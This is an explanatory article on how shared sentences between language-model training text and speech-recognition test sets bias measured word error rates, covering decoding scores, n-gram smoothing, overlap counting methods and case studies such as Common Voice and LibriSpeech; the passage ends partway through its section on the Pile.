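# How overlap between language-model training text and test sentences biases word error rates, and what filtering does to the estimate

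## How does a language model help a speech recogniser, and how is the result scored?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into written text. Many word sequences sound nearly alike, so recognisers commonly combine evidence from the audio with a language model, which assigns probabilities to word sequences. Developers train the language model on large collections of text, then measure the whole recogniser's word error rate (WER), roughly the share of words it gets wrong, on recordings whose correct transcripts they already have. Sometimes the training text and the test transcripts overlap. Training the language model on test sentences can lower the measured WER below what users would see on new speech, and removing the shared sentences can raise it above that level.

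### Choosing between transcripts that sound alike

A language model helps a speech recogniser choose between word sequences that sound similar. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish". The audio alone may not be enough to tell them apart, but "back soonish" is more probable in English, so the recogniser should prefer it.

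The standard statistical formulation, which Chelba, in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling*, sets out, has the recogniser look for the word sequence with the highest probability given the audio. Bayes' rule splits that probability into P(audio given words), which an acoustic model estimates, and P(words), which the language model estimates. (The rule also has a divisor, the probability of the audio itself, but it is the same for every candidate and cannot change the ranking.) Working systems take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and add two adjustable numbers. In the form that Cohen, Raj and Keshet (2025), in *Guiding an Automatic Speech Recognition Decoder using Large Language Models*, give, the recogniser outputs the transcript that maximises

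score = log P(audio given words) + a × log P(words) + b × number of words

The language-model weight, a, sets how much the language model counts relative to the audio. Probability theory alone would set it to 1. *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a draft chapter from an earlier edition of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, explains that this fails because older acoustic models cut the audio into slices of about a hundredth of a second and multiply the slices' probabilities as though they were independent. Neighbouring slices are very similar, so the model counts much the same evidence repeatedly, which gives the audio too much influence. Many systems of that period used a weight between 5 and 15 to compensate.

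In an invented example, the audio term is −1,200 for "back soonish" and −1,190 for "bassoon dish", so the wrong transcript matches the sound slightly better, while log P(words) is −16 and −24 respectively. With a = 1 the totals are −1,216 and −1,214, so the wrong transcript scores higher. With a = 10 they are −1,360 and −1,430, so the right one scores much higher. The number b makes no difference here because both candidates have five words.

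The value of b matters when the candidates differ in length. Every extra word multiplies P(words) by another factor below one, so the language model already penalises length, and increasing a strengthens this penalty. Without b, the recogniser would tend to favour transcripts with few, long words. A positive b offsets part of the penalty, and a negative b adds to it.

Developers find a and b by trial. In *Whisper-LM*, de Zuazo, Navas and colleagues (2025) added language models to Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser, for Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. They ran about 100 trials per language on training and validation recordings, and kept the test recordings out of the search because a and b quickly overfit the data used to tune them. Whisper and many other current models estimate P(words given audio) directly, and systems use that estimate as the first term of the score. Cohen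 and colleagues point out that the resulting score no longer has a clean probabilistic meaning, though it performs well.

### Where the language model sits

The oldest method still in common use adds an n-gram model during decoding, when the recogniser searches for the best transcript. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it, using counts from its training text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example corpus of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham", "am" follows "I" in two of its three occurrences, so the model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I". Plain counting would give zero probability to any sequence missing from the training text, so real models move a little probability to unseen sequences, a step known as smoothing. Chelba cites a measurement in which 21% of the three-word sequences in test data were absent from a 38-million-word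 training corpus, even with a vocabulary of only 5,000 words. During decoding, the recogniser extends several partial transcripts in parallel and adds the n-gram score to a transcript's total each time it completes a word. De Zuazo and colleagues added 5-gram models trained on 27 million sentences per language to Whisper models they had tuned, which cut WER by up to 51% on recordings of the same kind as the tuning data and by up to 34% on other kinds.

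A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on billions of words or more to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can be used after the recogniser has produced a list of its best candidate transcripts. In rescoring, the LLM's score for each candidate helps to reorder the list, but reordering cannot recover a word that is missing from every candidate. In rewriting, the candidates go into the LLM's prompt and the LLM writes a new transcript, which can contain words that appear in none of them. In both uses the LLM receives only text, not the audio. To avoid this, Cohen and colleagues have the LLM propose the next piece of the transcript at each step, and the acoustic model scores how well each proposal fits the sound.

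The newest arrangement builds the LLM into the recogniser. *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) describes the usual parts. A speech encoder turns the audio into a long sequence of numerical vectors. A projector, usually a small network, shortens that sequence and maps it into the space in which the LLM represents words. The LLM then generates the transcript from the projected sequence, one piece at a time. Developers often leave the LLM fixed and train only small added parts. The LLM's input resembles a bad transcript more than it resembles sound. *Text-only adaptation in LLM-based ASR through text denoising* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the projected form of "yes that would be" resembled "mmy Z YesssS S SGS that Will B be S S". On this view, the LLM cleans up noisy text. The basic design has no separate weight a to turn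 down, because the LLM's knowledge of text and the evidence from the audio are combined inside one network.

These systems are now among the best. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks 86 recognisers, and in the ranking of 27 March 2026, six of the ten with the lowest average WER on short English recordings used an LLM in this way. Their averages ran from 5.5% to 6.0%. The leader averaged 5.4%, and it generated text with a transformer network that had not been separately trained on text, as an LLM is.

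### Scoring the transcript and scoring the language model

To compute WER, a program lines up the recogniser's output with the correct transcript so that the number of mismatches is as small as possible. It then counts the words that the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct transcript

Chelba gives a short example from telephone-style speech.

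| Correct | up | upstate | new | york | somewhere | uh | over | over | – | huge | areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | – | upstate | new | york | somewhere | uh | all | all | the | huge | areas |
| Error | deletion | | | | | | substitution | substitution | insertion | | |

The correct transcript has ten words and the output has four errors, so the WER is 40%. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. WER also depends on how the scorer cleans the text beforehand. Srivastav and colleagues strip punctuation, capitals and filler words, and standardise numbers and spelling. Under their rules, "uh" would disappear from both rows, leaving four errors in nine words, or 44%.

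WER needs a full run of the recogniser. Perplexity is a cheaper measure that needs only the language model and some text. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ given w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where wᵢ is the i-th word and the sum runs over all N words. Lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over three possible words at every step has a perplexity of 3. Jurafsky and Martin then take a model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "blue" and "green" 0.1 each, and find a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". On real newspaper text, with 38 million words of training data, a model that ignored context scored 962, one that looked at the previous word 170, and one that looked at the previous two words 109.

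A drop in perplexity does not guarantee a drop in WER, because recognition depends on whether the correct words score higher than words that sound like them. Ueberla's *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models* illustrates this with two models. The first gives "are" a probability of 0.4 and "bar" 0.3, while the second gives "are" 0.1 and "bar" 0.2. When someone says "bar", the first model gives the correct word a higher probability than the second does, but it is more likely to produce an error because it gives the similar-sounding "are" an even higher probability. On thirty test utterances from a task with a 500-word vocabulary, Ueberla found a rank correlation of only −0.42 between perplexity and recognition accuracy. Thirty utterances is a very small sample, but the example does not depend on them.

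The audio also leaves the language model far fewer plausible words to choose from. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, trained LLMs and built recognisers around them. One LLM had a perplexity of about 126 on unseen sentences from LibriSpeech, a widely used set of audiobook recordings. With the audio as well, perplexity on LibriSpeech test sentences fell below 2 in every recogniser they report. The language model still matters when the audio fits several wordings about equally well.

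### What the test is meant to estimate

A WER on a test set matters as an estimate of the WER the recogniser would reach on new sentences from the same population, with a language model trained independently of those sentences. Chelba states the same two conditions for judging a language model, that nobody used the test text to fit the model and that the text comes from the source the model is meant to represent. The population is the kind of speech the recogniser will face. Jurafsky and Martin say that the test set for a system that transcribes chemistry lectures should be text of chemistry lectures.

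A test set can be independent of the training text and still share sentences with it, since phrases like "thank you very much" turn up in any large body of text. A recogniser benefits from such coincidences in daily use, so they belong in the target figure. Independence rules out the extra overlap that arises when the test set and the training text draw on the same book or website.

The bias is optimistic when the procedure systematically lowers the measured WER relative to the target, and pessimistic when it raises it. A larger test set reduces the random variation in the estimate but does not change either bias.

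### Sharing the text, or the text and the audio

Text-only sharing is one of two ways a test sentence can appear in a recogniser's training data. The sentence is in the language model's training text, but the recogniser has not been trained on a recording of anyone speaking it. This can easily happen with LibriSpeech, because its recordings are readings of books from Project Gutenberg, a website of free e-books that LLM developers often include in their training text. Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, has the same problem with sentences from Wikipedia. In the decoding rule, text-only sharing changes P(words) but not the acoustic model.

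In text-with-audio sharing, the recogniser has trained on the test recording or on another person's reading of the same sentence. It may have learned the voice and recording conditions as well as the words. A model like Whisper learns to predict words from audio paired with transcripts, so it has no separate language model that could cause the bias or be replaced.

*Speech Encoder Fusion for LLM-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a possible case of text-only overlap. On Dutch recordings, an LLM that received both the speech and a first-draft transcript clearly beat an LLM that corrected the draft from text alone. On LibriSpeech, the text-only corrector beat the LLMs that received speech. The paper suggests that part of the reason may be that the LLM's training data included LibriSpeech's source text. Another possible reason it gives is that the text-only corrector uses none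 of its trained parameters to interpret sound. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

Tseng and colleagues examine text-only sharing, as do de Zuazo and colleagues. The Open ASR Leaderboard's precautions are aimed at sharing that includes the recordings. Srivastav and colleagues concede that they cannot fully guarantee that no model trained on a test set. They use several test sets, so that a suspiciously good result on one stands out, and every track includes at least one whose licence forbids commercial use, which should deter companies from training on it. A licence on recordings offers little protection when the sentences are also on a public website, where an LLM's developers can collect them without using the audio.

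## How does having read a test sentence lower the measured error rate?

A recogniser makes an error when a wrong transcript scores higher than the correct one. If the test sentence is in the language model's training text, the correct transcript's score goes up. Sometimes the increase is enough to give it the highest score, which lowers the measured error rate because the recogniser avoids an error it would have made on new speech.

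### The rival's lead

What matters is the lead that the highest-scoring wrong transcript (the rival) has over the correct one:

lead = score of the rival − score of the correct transcript

The recognizer makes an error when the rival transcript's lead over the correct one is positive. Suppose that having the test sentence in the training text raises log P(words) by g for the correct transcript and by h for the rival. The lead then falls by a × (g − h), where a is the language-model weight, and the error goes away only if this fall is larger than the original lead. The rival's probability also rises because it usually differs from the correct transcript in only a word or two. Training on the sentence makes the words they have in common more probable in both, and that part of the gain cancels.

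In an invented example, a speaker says two seven-word sentences, "she studied the heron by the weir" and "he sold the mare in the spring". The recogniser outputs "herring" for "heron" and, because a passing lorry drowns out most of the word, "mayor" for "mare". The language-model weight is 2. Sharing raises log P(words) by 10 for each correct transcript and leaves the rivals unchanged. (The candidates have equal lengths, so the totals leave out b.)

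| Transcript | Audio term | log P(words), not shared | Total | log P(words), shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heron (correct) | −310 | −41 | −392 | −31 | −372 |
| herring | −304 | −36 | −376 | −36 | −376 |
| mare (correct) | −280 | −38 | −356 | −28 | −336 |
| mayor | −262 | −35 | −332 | −35 | −332 |

When the test sentences also appear in the language model's training text, each correct transcript gains 20 points. The incorrect transcript with "herring" led the correct one by 16 points, so that error disappears. The incorrect transcript with "mayor" led by 24, so that error remains. WER on the 14 words falls from 14.3% to 7.1%, although the recogniser is no better at telling "heron" from "herring" in any other sentence.

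Having a test sentence in the training text cannot improve a transcript that was already correct. It can occasionally cause an error if the test set contains near-duplicates. For example, if the training text includes the test sentence "the train leaves on Tuesday" and a speaker says "the train leaves on Thursday", the overlap makes the language model assign a higher probability to the wrong transcript.

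### What one copy does to an n-gram model

In an n-gram model, a single copy of a sentence in the training text can make g very large. Most long word sequences are rare, so a run of four words may occur only once there. Plain counting would then give probability 1 to the word that followed it.

Smoothing reduces this effect, because a single occurrence is poor evidence about new text. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, imagines a training text that contains "party on" twenty times, once followed by the name "Stan". Plain counting makes the probability of "Stan" after "party on" 1/20, which is far too high. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, describe how Church and Gale measured this kind of overestimate by counting word pairs in 22 million words of newswire and then in another 22 million. Pairs that occurred four times in the first half occurred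 3.23 times on average in the second, and pairs that occurred once in the first occurred 0.448 times on average in the second. For counts from two to nine, subtracting 0.75 gives quite a good estimate of the average count in the second half.

Discounting the probability of word sequences seen once in training is right for independent text. But when a test sentence also appears in the training text, each of its sequences that occurs once in training is certain to occur again, so the discounted estimate is much too low for that sentence. Even this low estimate gives the recogniser an advantage it would not have on independent text.

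Interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing builds on this discount. Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, compared the main smoothing methods and found that variants of this one consistently did best. For a word w after a given context,

P(w given context) = max(count of context followed by w − d, 0) / count of context + λ × P(w given the context without its first word)

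where d is the discount. The factor λ is d times the number of different words that follow the context in the training text, divided by the count of the context. It hands the probability that the discount removed to the model with the shorter context. (For shorter contexts, the method counts how many different words come before a sequence instead of how often the sequence occurs. Otherwise "Kong", which is common but nearly always follows "Hong", would get too much probability in other places.)

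Now take a 5-gram model with d = 0.75 and a four-word context that occurs only in the shared sentence. Its count is 1 and it has one recorded next word. The first term for that word is (1 − 0.75)/1 = 0.25, and the second term can only add to it. If the word would otherwise have had a probability of 0.0001, its log probability rises by ln(0.25/0.0001), or 7.8 nats. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.)

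The gain is much smaller if the word was already likely, or if the context was already common:

| Four-word context before sharing | Probability of next word before | Probability after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| never occurred | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 7.8 nats |
| never occurred | 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.2 nats |
| occurred 999 times, never with this word | 0.0001 | about 0.00035 | about 1.3 nats |

These figures hold the shorter contexts fixed, but the copy adds to their counts too. If the three-word context is also new, the word's probability is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44.

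Meanwhile, the rival loses 0.3 nats, because a different word in the same place now gets only the λ share, 0.75 of its earlier probability. The correct word also helps to predict the next four words, so it belongs to five overlapping five-word sequences, all in the shared sentence. The rival's versions of these sequences contain the wrong word, so the shared sentence has none of them. One misrecognised word can therefore put the correct transcript ahead at up to five places. At a weight of 2, a 7.8-nat gain at just one of them would remove a rival's lead of 15.

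The calculation assumes that the wording still matches after the developers have cleaned both texts, and that the model keeps sequences that occur only once. KenLM, the toolkit that de Zuazo and colleagues used, keeps them by default, but the SRILM toolkit does not. Stolcke (2010), in *why some trigrams are lost?*, explained to a user that SRILM by default requires sequences of three or more items to occur at least twice. The user had trained a three-word model on "a b a b a d a e" and got only one three-item sequence. In that text, only "a b a" occurs twice. With this setting, one shared copy adds no long sequences, but two copies do, and popular web text is often duplicated.

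The size of the discount matters less. Jurafsky and Martin mention 0.5 as a possible discount for single occurrences, which would raise the minimum probability to 0.5. Developers can also estimate the discount from the training text as

d = n₁ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sequences that occur exactly once and exactly twice. It equals 0.75 when the single occurrences outnumber the double ones by six to one. At eighteen to one it is 0.9, which lowers the minimum probability to 0.1 and the gain in the first row of the table to 6.9 nats. Chen and Goodman's modified version of the method has separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more. Its formula for a count of one simplifies to the same expression, so the example is unchanged.

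The calculation does not include the amount of other training text, so a context that occurs once in 27 million sentences gives its next word the same 0.25 as one that occurs once in a thousand. Adding text weakens the effect only when the new text contains the same four words.

### Building the bias on purpose

Speech engineers use the same effect deliberately when they clean training data. Their recordings often come with unreliable transcripts, such as television subtitles, and they need to find the parts that match the audio. An ordinary recogniser is a poor check because its own errors also make its output differ from the transcript. The engineers therefore train a "biased" language model on the transcript they are checking. The recogniser then reproduces the transcript wherever the audio is compatible with it, so any remaining difference is more likely to be an error in the transcript.

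*run_cleanup_segmentation.sh* (Manohar and Povey, 2016), a script for the Kaldi speech-recognition toolkit, uses biased language models to select the stretches of training audio that match their transcripts. *The Development of the Cambridge University Alignment Systems* (2015) describes a similar approach for BBC television, with one biased language model for each week of broadcasts.

Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Exploring Methods for the Automatic Detection of Errors in Manual Transcription* (2019), measured how much the bias helps in finding transcription errors. People had checked the transcripts of all 11,903 Mandarin recordings and found mistakes in 1,810. For each recording, the team trained a 4-gram Kneser-Ney model on that one transcript and mixed in the 100 most frequent words of the general training data, so that the recogniser could depart from the transcript where the audio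 didn't match it. They then flagged recordings where the recogniser's output differed from the transcript by more than a threshold.

The equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent, was 38.6% with a general language model and 32.0% with the biased ones. The general recogniser had a WER of 10.7% even against the corrected transcripts, so many of its disagreements with the transcripts were its own mistakes. The biased models probably lowered the equal error rate by removing some of those mistakes. A sentence shared between the training and test text lowers the measured WER in the same way.

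Both methods missed mistakes involving words that sound the same, which are common in Mandarin. If the transcript contains the wrong word, the audio fits it as well as the right one, so the choice between them depends on the language model.

These results are good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size, because a model trained on one sentence plus 100 common words is far more biased than one that has read the sentence among millions of others. Wang and colleagues also report only how well the biased recogniser found faulty transcripts, not its WER.

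### Names and rare words

Some errors cannot be corrected by any finite gain in probability. Goodman points out that a recogniser cannot output a word to which its language model gives zero probability, however clear the audio. Traditional n-gram models have a fixed vocabulary, which Chen and Goodman say is usually tens of thousands of words or less, with a single "unknown word" standing for everything else. Goodman's experiments used 58,546 words. If a test sentence contains a surname or village name outside the vocabulary, the recogniser is certain to make an error.

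If the developers take the vocabulary from training text that includes the test sentences, the village's name is included. The recogniser can then output the name, and the copy of the sentence in the training text makes it probable at the point where it occurs in the test sentence. One occurrence is enough to add the name if the developers keep every word in the text, but not if they keep only the most frequent ones.

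Whisper and LLMs build words from smaller pieces, so they can spell names that are not in any word list. An n-gram model added to such a recogniser may still treat a name as unknown. In the scheme that Jurafsky and Martin describe, an unknown word gets a share of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which is at most 1/58,546 with Goodman's vocabulary. If overlap raises this probability to 0.25, the gain is at least 9.6 nats, more than for the ordinary word in the earlier example. Overlap therefore tends to help most with rare names, which recognisers also often get wrong on new speech.

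### A weight tuned on shared sentences

The sentences that developers use to tune the language-model weight can also be in the language model's training text. The model then predicts them unusually well, so tuning produces a weight that is too high for new speech.

A higher weight then multiplies the gain on any shared test sentence. In the earlier example, the shared "mare" is ahead of "mayor" by 7 in log P(words) and behind by 18 on the audio. At a weight of 2 the language model contributes 14 points and the error stays, but at a weight of 3 it contributes 21 and the error disappears. On a sentence that is not shared, the same change can introduce an error. If the audio favours "the keeper fed the stoat" over "the keeper fed the goat" by 5 points and the language model favours "goat" by 2, the recogniser correctly chooses "stoat" by one point at a weight of 2 and wrongly chooses "goat"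 by one point at a weight of 3. The higher weight can therefore improve the test score while making performance on new speech worse.

De Zuazo and colleagues' results may contain an example. They tuned the n-gram model's weight on Common Voice recordings and checked only their evaluation sets for overlap. More than three quarters of the Spanish Common Voice test sentences were in the n-gram model's training text, so many of the tuning sentences probably were too. With the tuned weight, the n-gram model cut one large Whisper model's WER on the Spanish Common Voice test from 4.43% to 3.57%, but raised it from 4.87% to 5.69% on Spanish audiobook recordings, none of whose test sentences were in the training text. A mismatch in style is not an obvious explanation for the increase, because the main source of the training text was the same audiobook project.

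De Zuazo and colleagues raise another possible explanation. To save time, they tuned the language model's weight only on the smallest Whisper model and reused it for the larger ones, which get more from the audio and probably need less help from a language model. This fits the audiobook results, where the two smallest models improved and the five larger ones got worse. But model size alone does not easily explain why the larger models still improved by 18% to 25% on Common Voice with the same weight. Overlap between the n-gram text and the test sentences would explain that improvement, and so might the team's adaptation of Whisper itself to Common Voice recordings. Tuning on sentences known to be absent from the n-gram text would have helped to separate these explanations.

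The same problem affects the discounts. Chen and Goodman got their best results by choosing the discounts on separate held-out text. If that text is also in the training text, every sequence in it has already occurred, so the search will push the discounts towards zero. This gives even more weight to sequences that occur only once in the training text. Goodman avoided these problems by using three non-overlapping sets of text for training, tuning and testing.

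### When probability rises and the error rate does not

A higher probability for the correct word does not by itself prevent an error, as Ueberla's example of "are" and "bar" illustrates. A good recogniser already gets most words right, so most of the gain in probability from overlap goes to those words and removes no errors.

Even without any overlap between training and test text, perplexity usually changes much more than WER. Goodman combined several language-modelling techniques and cut perplexity by 38% compared with a standard three-word model, while WER fell by 8.9%. One of the techniques was a cache, which raises the probability of words that have occurred recently. He notes that caches tend to give relatively large improvements in perplexity and relatively small ones in WER.

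Chen and Goodman built 20 three-word models with different smoothing methods and amounts of training text, and used each to rescore candidate transcripts of broadcast news. Across the models, WER fell by about 5.4 percentage points each time perplexity halved. At that rate, a 2% fall in perplexity would lower WER by about 0.16 points. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because their recogniser got roughly a third or more of the words wrong, which left many more errors to remove than a modern system has.

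Having read a test sentence usually raises the probability an LLM gives it only slightly. Training changes the same parameters for every passage, and each passage has little influence, whereas in an n-gram model's table of counts one sentence can be the only entry for a context. Tseng and colleagues found that LLMs trained on test books gave the shared sentences higher probabilities but barely changed the recogniser's error rate. They suspect that the gains were too small to reorder the candidate transcripts.

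The correct transcript also has to be among the candidates when the recogniser adds the language-model score. De Zuazo and colleagues' recogniser kept five partial transcripts at a time. It added the score only at the ends of words, once a transcript had at least four tokens (words or pieces of words). If the correct opening had dropped out of the five by then, overlap between the training text and the test sentence could not bring it back.

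In their experiments, adding an LLM cut WER on the Common Voice tests by at most 23%, less than half of the n-gram model's largest cut. The score they took from the LLM was the probability of its most likely next token, not the probability of the words in the transcript. A shared sentence could raise this score only by making the LLM more certain of what came next, so the smaller improvement is weak evidence that LLMs are less affected by sharing.

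## How much test text is shared, and do error rates follow the overlap?

Speech tests and language models often contain the same sentences because their developers take text from the same sources, such as Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg. These sources have sentences that volunteers can read aloud and anyone may republish, which speech tests need, and they provide the large amounts of easily downloaded text needed to train language models.

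### Why the same text ends up on both sides

Volunteers for the Common Voice project record themselves reading sentences aloud (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019). For a language with more than 500,000 Wikipedia articles, the project extracts a first batch of sentences from Wikipedia. Speakers of any language can add more through a web tool, which checks features such as sentence length, numerals and foreign letters. Two out of three reviewers must then approve each sentence. These checks make the sentences easier to read aloud, but none of them would catch a sentence that language-model developers have already downloaded.

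LibriSpeech has the same problem with Project Gutenberg. Tseng and colleagues list five public collections of LLM training text that include Gutenberg books: the Pile, ROOTS, RedPajama v1, Dolma and TxT360. Meta trained Llama 1 on each Gutenberg book about twice on average.

The Catalan test set in Common Voice overlaps far less with language-model training text than the Basque, Galician and Spanish ones do. The organisers of the Catalan part got sentences from authors, publishers and public bodies instead of relying on text from the web.

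Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, attribute the wider problem to a division of labour. The designer of a test used to specify both the training set and the test set, and could keep them apart. Now LLM developers choose the training text, often without releasing it, while other people write the tests and often publish them in full. Published test material can then enter training text if web crawlers collect it from sites such as GitHub, or if a company stores the test questions that researchers send to its model and later trains on them. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, counting only results released before September 2024. Nine developers had released enough for outsiders to judge the overlap, either the training data or overlap figures with the method used to calculate them.

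### Ways of counting

Even with the training text in hand, there are several ways to count overlap, and they can give very different answers.

The simplest way to measure overlap is to look for whole test sentences in the training text. De Zuazo and colleagues did this for their four languages, after removing punctuation, capitals and accents from both the test sentences and the training text so that "¿Qué hora es?" would match "que hora es". Whole-sentence matching is easy to interpret, but a sentence that differs by a single word counts as new.

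LLM developers mostly look for shared n-grams instead, which are runs of n words or tokens. Zhang and colleagues sort the resulting scores into three types and illustrate them with the sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics", which has 12 words and therefore ten runs of three words. Suppose that three of those runs, "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how", also occur in the training text.

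- Binary overlap is 1 if any run matches and 0 otherwise. Here it is 1.
- Jaccard overlap is the share of runs that match, here 3/10.
- Token overlap is the share of words that lie inside at least one matching run. "This is a fake" and "for showing how" make seven words, so it is 7/12.

The choice of n matters as much as the choice of score. For example, an invented 20-word test sentence might read "on market days the ferry left the island at dawn and came back after dark with coal flour and letters", while the training text has the same sentence with "noon" in place of "dawn".

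| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence | no match |
| Binary, runs of 13 words | no match |
| Binary, runs of 5 words | match |
| Jaccard, runs of 5 words | 11 of 16 runs, or 69% |
| Token, runs of 5 words | 19 of 20 words, or 95% |

Every run of 13 words in this sentence includes the tenth word, so changing that word removes all the 13-word matches. A 5-gram language model trained on this text would still have most of the sentence in its tables. The five-word counts are the relevant ones for such a model because it never uses more than five words at a time.

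Thirteen tokens is nevertheless the most common choice among the LLM developers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed. It makes sense for long exam questions, because a run that long rarely recurs by chance. But speech prompts are short, and an eight-word sentence has no run of 13 words, so this method cannot flag it even if the training text contains it exactly. OpenAI avoided this problem when it checked GPT-4 by searching for three random 50-character pieces of each test example, or for the whole example if it was shorter than 50 characters.

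Overlap can also be measured without fixing n in advance. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), a study of texts used in reading-time experiments, finds the longest run of tokens that each passage shares with the training text and counts how often that run occurs there. For the ferry sentence, the longest run would be ten words. Small differences in wording still affect this measure, as the paper acknowledges.

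Matching runs of words also give little indication of why two texts match. Zhang and colleagues found matches between test sets and the Pile that came from newspaper quotations, song lyrics, product names and stock phrases such as "please feel free to give me a call". Stock phrases would turn up in any large body of text, so matching them is not a sign that the test has leaked. Searching for matching runs also cannot detect a translation or a paraphrase. This matters little for an n-gram model, which gains almost nothing from a paraphrase, but it could matter for an LLM.

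### A Hausa test: 36% or 9%

A small medical speech test for Hausa, a West African language, shows the effect of the unit clearly. In *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR*, Ankeli, Luqman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model trained on health news would help a general recogniser with medical speech. They trained a 4-gram model on 19,421 sentences from the health pages of BBC Hausa and Deutsche Welle. Ten speakers then read 25 test sentences.

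Nine of the 25 sentences (36%) contain at least one four-word run that is also in the medical training text, but only 18 of the sentences' 198 four-word runs (9%) are in that text. The first figure, binary overlap, depends heavily on sentence length, because a 20-word sentence has 17 four-word runs that could match and a five-word sentence has two. The second figure is closer to what the 4-gram model can use.

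These matches are probably coincidences. The team had an LLM, Claude Sonnet 5, draft the test sentences rather than taking them from a website, and two doctors reviewed them and corrected the wording of nine. The figures therefore give a rough idea of how much overlap to expect between newly written sentences and a training text of only 19,421 sentences on the same subject. With 27 million training sentences, far more four-word runs would match by chance, and binary overlap at that length would flag nearly every test sentence.

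The error rates also suggest that the overlap had little effect. The recogniser's WER was 29.56% without a language model, 23.55% with the medical model, and 23.96% with a general Hausa model trained on image descriptions, tweets and other everyday text. If the shared medical phrases had caused most of the improvement, the medical model should have had a larger advantage over the general one. However, Ankeli and colleagues did not count the general model's overlap with the test, and 25 sentences are too few to detect small effects. The 95% interval around the medical model's WER runs from about 19% to 29%.

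### Sharing inside a speech corpus

The most extreme overlap on record was inside a speech corpus, between the training and test recordings of Mozilla's first Common Voice release. In *Common Voice v1 corpus design problems, overlapping train/test/dev sentences*, the speech researcher bmilde counted the distinct sentences in each part. Of the 2,362 sentences in the test set, 2,355 were also in the training set. So were 2,401 of the 2,410 sentences in the development set, which researchers use for tuning.

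This happened because thousands of volunteers had read the same few thousand sentences, and the training and test sets were not split by sentence. A recogniser could therefore learn the test sentences as well as how people sound when reading them. The published setup for the Kaldi toolkit also trained its language model on only the 6,994 training sentences and reached a WER of 4%. As bmilde pointed out, this rewarded a system for recognising those roughly 7,000 sentences and little else.

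A Mozilla developer replied that the team would fix the problem in the next release. Ardila and colleagues report that by 2019 each speaker appeared in only one of the three sets, and the project had removed repeated sentences from them. The fix excluded much of the recorded speech. In version 6.1 of Common Voice, released in 2020, volunteers had recorded and validated 81 hours of Basque, but the official training set contained only about ten hours. Most of the rest was repeated readings.

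Agarwal and Zesch (2020), in *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, measured how such repetition affects the error rate. They trained Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser on three German datasets. They first split each dataset's recordings at random, ignoring repetition, which they thought most papers did unless they said otherwise. They then split the same amount of data so that no sentence appeared in more than one part.

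| Dataset | Hours of recordings | Hours without repeated sentences | WER, random split | WER, no shared sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA-De | 184 | 7 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| Common Voice, version 3 | 321 | 24 | 26.8% | 43.9% |
| M-AILABS | 233 | 233 | 17.5% | 17.1% |

M-AILABS serves as a control because it had no repeated sentences, and its error rate hardly changed. The error rates on the other two datasets rose sharply, most of all on TUDA-De, which had the most repetition. The recogniser trained on Common Voice's random split had a WER of 43.7% on M-AILABS, a different dataset, almost the same as the 43.9% from the corrected split. So 43.9% was probably a fair estimate for new speech, and the random split's 26.8% was far too low.

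On TUDA-De, sharing voices and microphones between training and test data affected WER less than sharing sentences. WER was 37.2% when the two sets shared sentences but not speakers. On a smaller part of the data, WER was 53.1% when they shared no microphones and 73.8% when they shared no sentences.

These increases should not be attributed to a language model having seen the test text. In TUDA-De, several microphones recorded each reading, so a random split could put the same person's reading of the same sentence, from different microphones, in both the training and test sets, which is the strongest form of text-with-audio sharing. Some of the increase may also be a real loss of accuracy, because holding out sentences leaves fewer distinct ones to train on, and TUDA-De had only seven hours of distinct speech to begin with.

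### LibriSpeech and Common Voice in the Pile

Cleaning up the splits doesn't remove overlap with text from outside the corpus. A test sentence that is not in the Common Voice training set can still be in a Wikipedia article that an LLM's developers have downloaded. Tseng and colleagues counted how often this happens in the Pile, a public text collection that several research groups have used to train LLMs.

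| Evaluation sets | Utterances | Utterances with text in the Pile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, development and test | 11,126 | 6,873 | 62% |
| Common Voice English, development and test | 32,796 | 10,388 | 32% |

LibriSpeech records which Gutenberg book each utterance comes from, and its evaluation sets draw on 210 of these books. The team searched for them in the Gutenberg part of the Pile using MinHash, which finds near-duplicates without comparing every text word by word.

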